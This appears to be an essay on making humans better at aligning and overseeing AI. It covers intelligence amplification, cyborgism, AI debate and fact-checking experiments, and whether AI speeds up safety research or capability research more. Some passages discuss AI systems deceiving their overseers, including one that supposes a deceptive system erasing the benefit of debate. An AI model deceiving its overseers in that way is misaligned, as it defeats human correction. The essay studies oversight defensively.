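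Companies often train a separate preference model to score answers, and Sharma and colleagues tested whether one would discourage disempowering replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit such replies from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the answer the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, even though the model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest making empowerment an explicit part of what preference models reward.

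The 2005 formula would be a poor choice for that purpose. Someone who asks Claude to write to a former partner can send more kinds of message than before, so their score in bits rises even if they regret what they send. Heitzig and Potham's measure would handle false beliefs better. A person who wrongly thinks a door is locked would score lower because they won't reach the room behind it. But the measure gives every possible goal the same weight, so the score would stay the same if an AI system changed which room the person wanted.

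## Making people better at aligning and overseeing AI

No known objective, including empowerment, is clearly safe to give a very powerful machine. Some researchers think the best way to align AI with what people intend is to make people more capable first. Augmented researchers might work out how to align a superhuman system. Even if they can't, people with good tools might catch the mistakes of AI systems that know more than they do. Experiments have tested only the second possibility, because there is no known solution to alignment to check researchers' answers against.

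### A second route to superhuman intelligence

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected something more intelligent than people to appear between 2005 and 2030. Most people who discussed this had an AI in mind, but Vinge pointed out that better networks and interfaces could also produce it by making people more intelligent. He called this intelligence amplification and thought it was probably the easier route, because the hardest problems in building a mind were already solved in people. He suggested, for example, allowing teams of people and computers to enter chess tournaments, and Kasparov played a match in León with computer assistance five years later.

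Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer than AI, but he couldn't. He thought amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Evolution has also left people inclined to treat competition as deadly, so a machine designed from scratch might be kinder. His worry applies more to a brain implant for a few hundred people than to software that anyone can use, but it is still a reason not to assume that making people more capable makes them safer.

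In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building an AI. He argued that anyone able to scan a brain into a computer and improve it, the extreme case, would have more computing power, and probably a better understanding of minds, than they would need to build an AI. He compared the plan to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747 instead of building the aircraft, which would be easier. He also warned that the brain is easily destabilized, so a person enhanced far beyond the normal range might go mad, and might be creative enough to build a dangerous AI. He thought milder enhancement would be safer but less useful, since a project that needs a brilliant person can look for one who already exists.

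Yudkowsky objected to waiting for human enhancement, not to enhancement itself. If enhancement turned out to be easier than AI, those who had worked on AI safety in the meantime would have lost little. But if AI turned out to be easier, and everyone had been waiting for smarter people to make it safe, the mistake could be fatal.

### Smarter people, if there is time

Yudkowsky has since become one of the best-known supporters of enhancement. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), he sees it as perhaps the main way to avoid a catastrophe, if people can first delay AGI. Biologists would use the delay to produce people intelligent enough to solve alignment, for example by choosing or editing the genes of embryos.

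tsvibt, who works on such methods, argues that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anybody with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. People may also get only one chance to build AGI safely, which means they can't learn by trial and error and have to think the problem through in advance. Extra intelligence should therefore help those who want AGI to be safe more than those who only want it to work. The history of AI gives this argument some support, because developers have got a long way by trying things and keeping whatever worked.

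tsvibt also argues that smarter AI researchers would see the danger more vividly and stop. It is hard to be confident of this, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic already warn of the danger in public and keep building AI. tsvibt asks whether anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk. If not, it would be a strange coincidence for the present level of intelligence to be exactly the safest. But a less intelligent humanity might never have managed to build AGI, so the answer is less obvious than tsvibt suggests.

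The main objection is that augmentation may take too long. A child whose parents chose its genes in 2027 would be 25 in 2052, so *We have to Upgrade* treats genetic methods as relevant only if AI develops slowly. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from the website of the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, answers "No" and compares augmented people to horses fitted with the machinery of 1908 and raced against the Model T. Brain implants wouldn't help much, since a screen already gets words into the brain about as fast as anyone can use them. The page still supports enhancement, in the hope that cleverer people will find a way out, but says it can't replace a halt to AI research. For genetic methods, that halt would have to last at least two decades, and no government has yet agreed to one.

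### Researchers who steer a language model

Software can reach researchers much sooner. *Cyborgism*, a 2023 essay, proposes that alignment researchers use a language model as an extension of their own thinking, rather than delegate tasks to it as they would to an assistant. The proposal centers on base models, which are trained only to predict text. A base model can continue any document, but its text drifts off topic and it has no goal of its own. The essay treats these traits as useful, with the model supplying variety and broad general knowledge while the person sets the goal, keeps track of the whole project and judges what is true.

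The main example is a program called Loom, which shows several possible continuations of a text as branches of a tree. The user cuts off the branches that have gone wrong and grows new ones from any point that looks promising. Ashby's way of counting choices shows how much more control this gives than a chat window. Somebody who picks one of five continuations at each of ten points supplies

10 × log₂5 ≈ 23 bits

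whereas somebody who accepts or rejects a finished answer supplies one bit at most. (They may still choose badly 10 times.)

*Cyborgism* acknowledges that most of the evidence for its method is anecdotal. It also warns that once a skilled user has spent a year pruning branches, the record of what they kept is ideal material for training a program to do the pruning, and that it will always be tempting to use it. Much of the industry has gone that way since 2023. Most people now use models further trained to be assistants or agents, which is the change the essay advised alignment researchers to avoid.

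### Improving people and AI together

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) proposes a partnership in which the AI has a larger part than in cyborgism, where only the person chooses the direction. Weston and Foerster, who both work at Meta, would rather train AI to do research with people than build a system that improves itself with no people involved, as many AI developers hope to do. Under their plan, people and AI would work together to choose problems, build the tests, design and run experiments, work out what went wrong and write up the results. Because the AI helps to choose the direction, the person has to contribute enough at each stage to notice when it is a bad one.

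The plan resembles Engelbart's bootstrapping, with an AI as a member of the group. Weston and Foerster expect it to be safer than self-improvement because people can correct the course at every step, and faster because AI can't yet do all the research alone. Like Licklider's claim, the one about speed holds only for a limited time, since they expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects. They also expect a successful programme to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. They want people to remain a necessary part of every kind of decision, but they don't explain what would keep people necessary once such a system exists.

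They would also like AI to help groups by collecting viewpoints, structuring debates and finding steps that people can agree on. In 1993, Vinge similarly suggested inventing "Rules of Order" for teams linked by computer. A committee deciding whether to release a model might ask an AI to forecast how often criminals would misuse it, map the arguments on each side, and identify the one assumption behind the members' disagreement. The members would still have to decide how much risk to accept. There is little evidence about whether tools like these lead to better decisions about AI, but there is more about whether an argument between two AI systems helps people reach the truth.

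### Judging an answer that you could not have found

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend when an equally capable opponent can expose it. They usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which may be true or false.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptics, to judge claims about it. AI debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single AI adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the single adviser argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, about half of them ended up wrong.

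But Rahman and colleagues made the adviser argue for the false answer about half the time, and few people would keep consulting an adviser like that. Their results make it possible to estimate what a better one would achieve. If p is the share of questions on which the adviser is right, and people respond to it just as they did in the experiment, then

final accuracy ≈ 0.38 + 0.46p

An adviser that was right 70% of the time would match the debate, and one that was right 95% of the time would bring people's accuracy to about 82%. So debate is mainly useful when people have no idea whether the AI is trying to mislead them, the case that worries alignment researchers. Ordinary advice from an honest and well-informed AI should work better.

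A larger experiment from October had a similar result with stronger debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about unfamiliar questions in science and technology, such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew commercially. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. However, the judges had only two answers to choose from, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't certain that the judges did better than chance after reading a debate.

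Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier. On panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. On diverse panels, minorities with the wrong answer were the ones who changed their minds more often.

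Having a weaker AI judge the debates would be much cheaper for companies, but Carro and colleagues found it unreliable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation. AI judges gained when they checked the critic's reasoning instead of summarising what each side had said, and only if the critic was better than they were at telling right answers from wrong ones.

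Another approach is to give people only the questions on which the AI is least confident. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. A fact-checking AI correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 87.7% of the time. People working alone were right 75.1% of the time, and a vote among several people was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers ran the AI up to 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the people's vote. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

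Jain and colleagues then tested ten ways of helping the people with those sentences. Showing them only the search results and quotations that the AI had found worked best, and raised the total to 91.3%. That is 3.6 points better than the AI alone, so the combination achieved synergy even though the AI was the better fact-checker overall. People who also saw the AI's verdict and its confidence trusted the AI too much. But as people got better at the job, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer made them worse. A company that relied on this method would have to keep testing it on its own staff.

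Courts have a similar problem with default judgments, which are rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit. Somebody has to check that each case meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that an AI assistant made reviewers faster and more accurate. The assistant alone also did better than unaided reviewers, but not by as much. Reviewers sometimes relied on the assistant too much but caught most of its mistakes. The paper recommends this kind of help for tasks where checking an answer is quicker than producing one.

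In all of these experiments somebody already knew the right answer, because the researchers needed it to score people. For example, careful human checkers decided which of Gemini's sentences were accurate. The people being tested stand in for a future in which no human expert knows the answer, and the AI stands in for a much stronger one. This is a reasonable substitute, but the judges in October gained 16 points from a debate between models that were trying to inform them as well as to win. A system that was trying to deceive its overseers, and was much better at it, might well eliminate that gain.

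### The same tools speed up capability research

A tool that makes safety researchers more productive will usually do the same for people making AI more powerful. *Cyborgism* calls this the weakest link in its case. It suggests avoiding public demonstrations and, if necessary, keeping the tools secret, but it expects the most effective barriers to hold back safety research the most. By contrast, faster AI research is one of Weston and Foerster's aims.

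AI already does a good deal of this research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) followed in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main figures. In October, agents working without human help finished 46% of the assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These percentages cover only the work that researchers chose to give to agents, so they don't measure the share of all research that agents do.

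The best outside evidence comes from METR, which had access to internal data for its November assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Readers can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

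Whether faster research makes people safer depends on whether safety research or capability research speeds up more. Suppose that dangerous AI is 10 years away at the old pace, and that making it safe would take 12. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, dangerous AI is five years away and making it safe takes six. Safety would then be one year late instead of two, so a shorter pause would close the gap. But governments would have five years to pass laws instead of 10, and enhanced children would take just as long to grow up. To finish first without a pause, safety research has to speed up by more than 1.2 times as much as capability research.

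There are reasons to expect the opposite. *Cyborgism* describes capability research as mostly trial and error with quick feedback, and alignment research as wordier, more philosophical and harder to test. Agents do best at work of the first kind. OpenAI put their success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, though it was only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Suppose AI makes some tasks 10 times faster, and that these make up 80% of capability research but 40% of safety research. By the same arithmetic that limited Licklider's savings, the speed-ups are

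capability: 1/(0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6

safety: 1/(0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.6

Dangerous AI would then arrive in 2.8 years and the means of making it safe in 7.7 years, a gap of nearly five years instead of two.

The 80% and 40% are invented, and the true figures depend on what safety research turns out to need. Much of that research already consists of training and testing models, which agents can speed up as easily as they speed up capability research. Some researchers think enough of this work will solve alignment, while others think alignment requires a deep understanding of intelligence that completing four-hour tasks won't produce. AI may soon speed up theoretical work too. Models have proved famous conjectures, and Weston and Foerster hope that AI with superhuman ability in machine learning theory could lead to provably safe systems. A computer could check such a proof, but people would still have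 to decide whether the theorem's definition of "safe" was the one they wanted.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people should try extremely hard to automate alignment research, which is awkward for advocates of augmentation. It describes two feedback loops, one in which better AI speeds up capability research and one in which it speeds up safety research. Its worst scenarios begin when the capability loop takes off, and making superintelligence safe might then require a huge amount of work in very little time. If capability researchers hand their work to agents while safety researchers insist on understanding every step, the safety researchers will fall behind. Augmenting safety researchers can let them keep pace only if companies also keep people involved in capability research, or slow it down.

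None of the figures from Anthropic, OpenAI or METR separates safety work from other work, so they can't show which is gaining more. Surveying the researchers would not settle the question. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report in May and concluded that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. Measuring the amount of code written would not settle it either, because coding is only part of research, as Kwa pointed out about Anthropic's figures.

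A fairer test would give safety and capabilities researchers the same AI and measure how much it speeds up each group. METR's November pilot has already measured this for capabilities researchers, finding a speed-up of about 1.8 times from a newer Claude model. For safety researchers, somebody could hide flaws in a set of AI models, such as a habit of lying about one subject, and measure how much faster the researchers find them with that Claude model. A speed-up well above 1.8 times would suggest that safety research gains more, at least for flaws that people know how to plant.

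Companies can also favour safety by letting safety researchers use more AI, without having to invent a tool that only they can use. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. OpenAI could publish what share of its researchers' total AI use went to safety research, and whether that share was rising.
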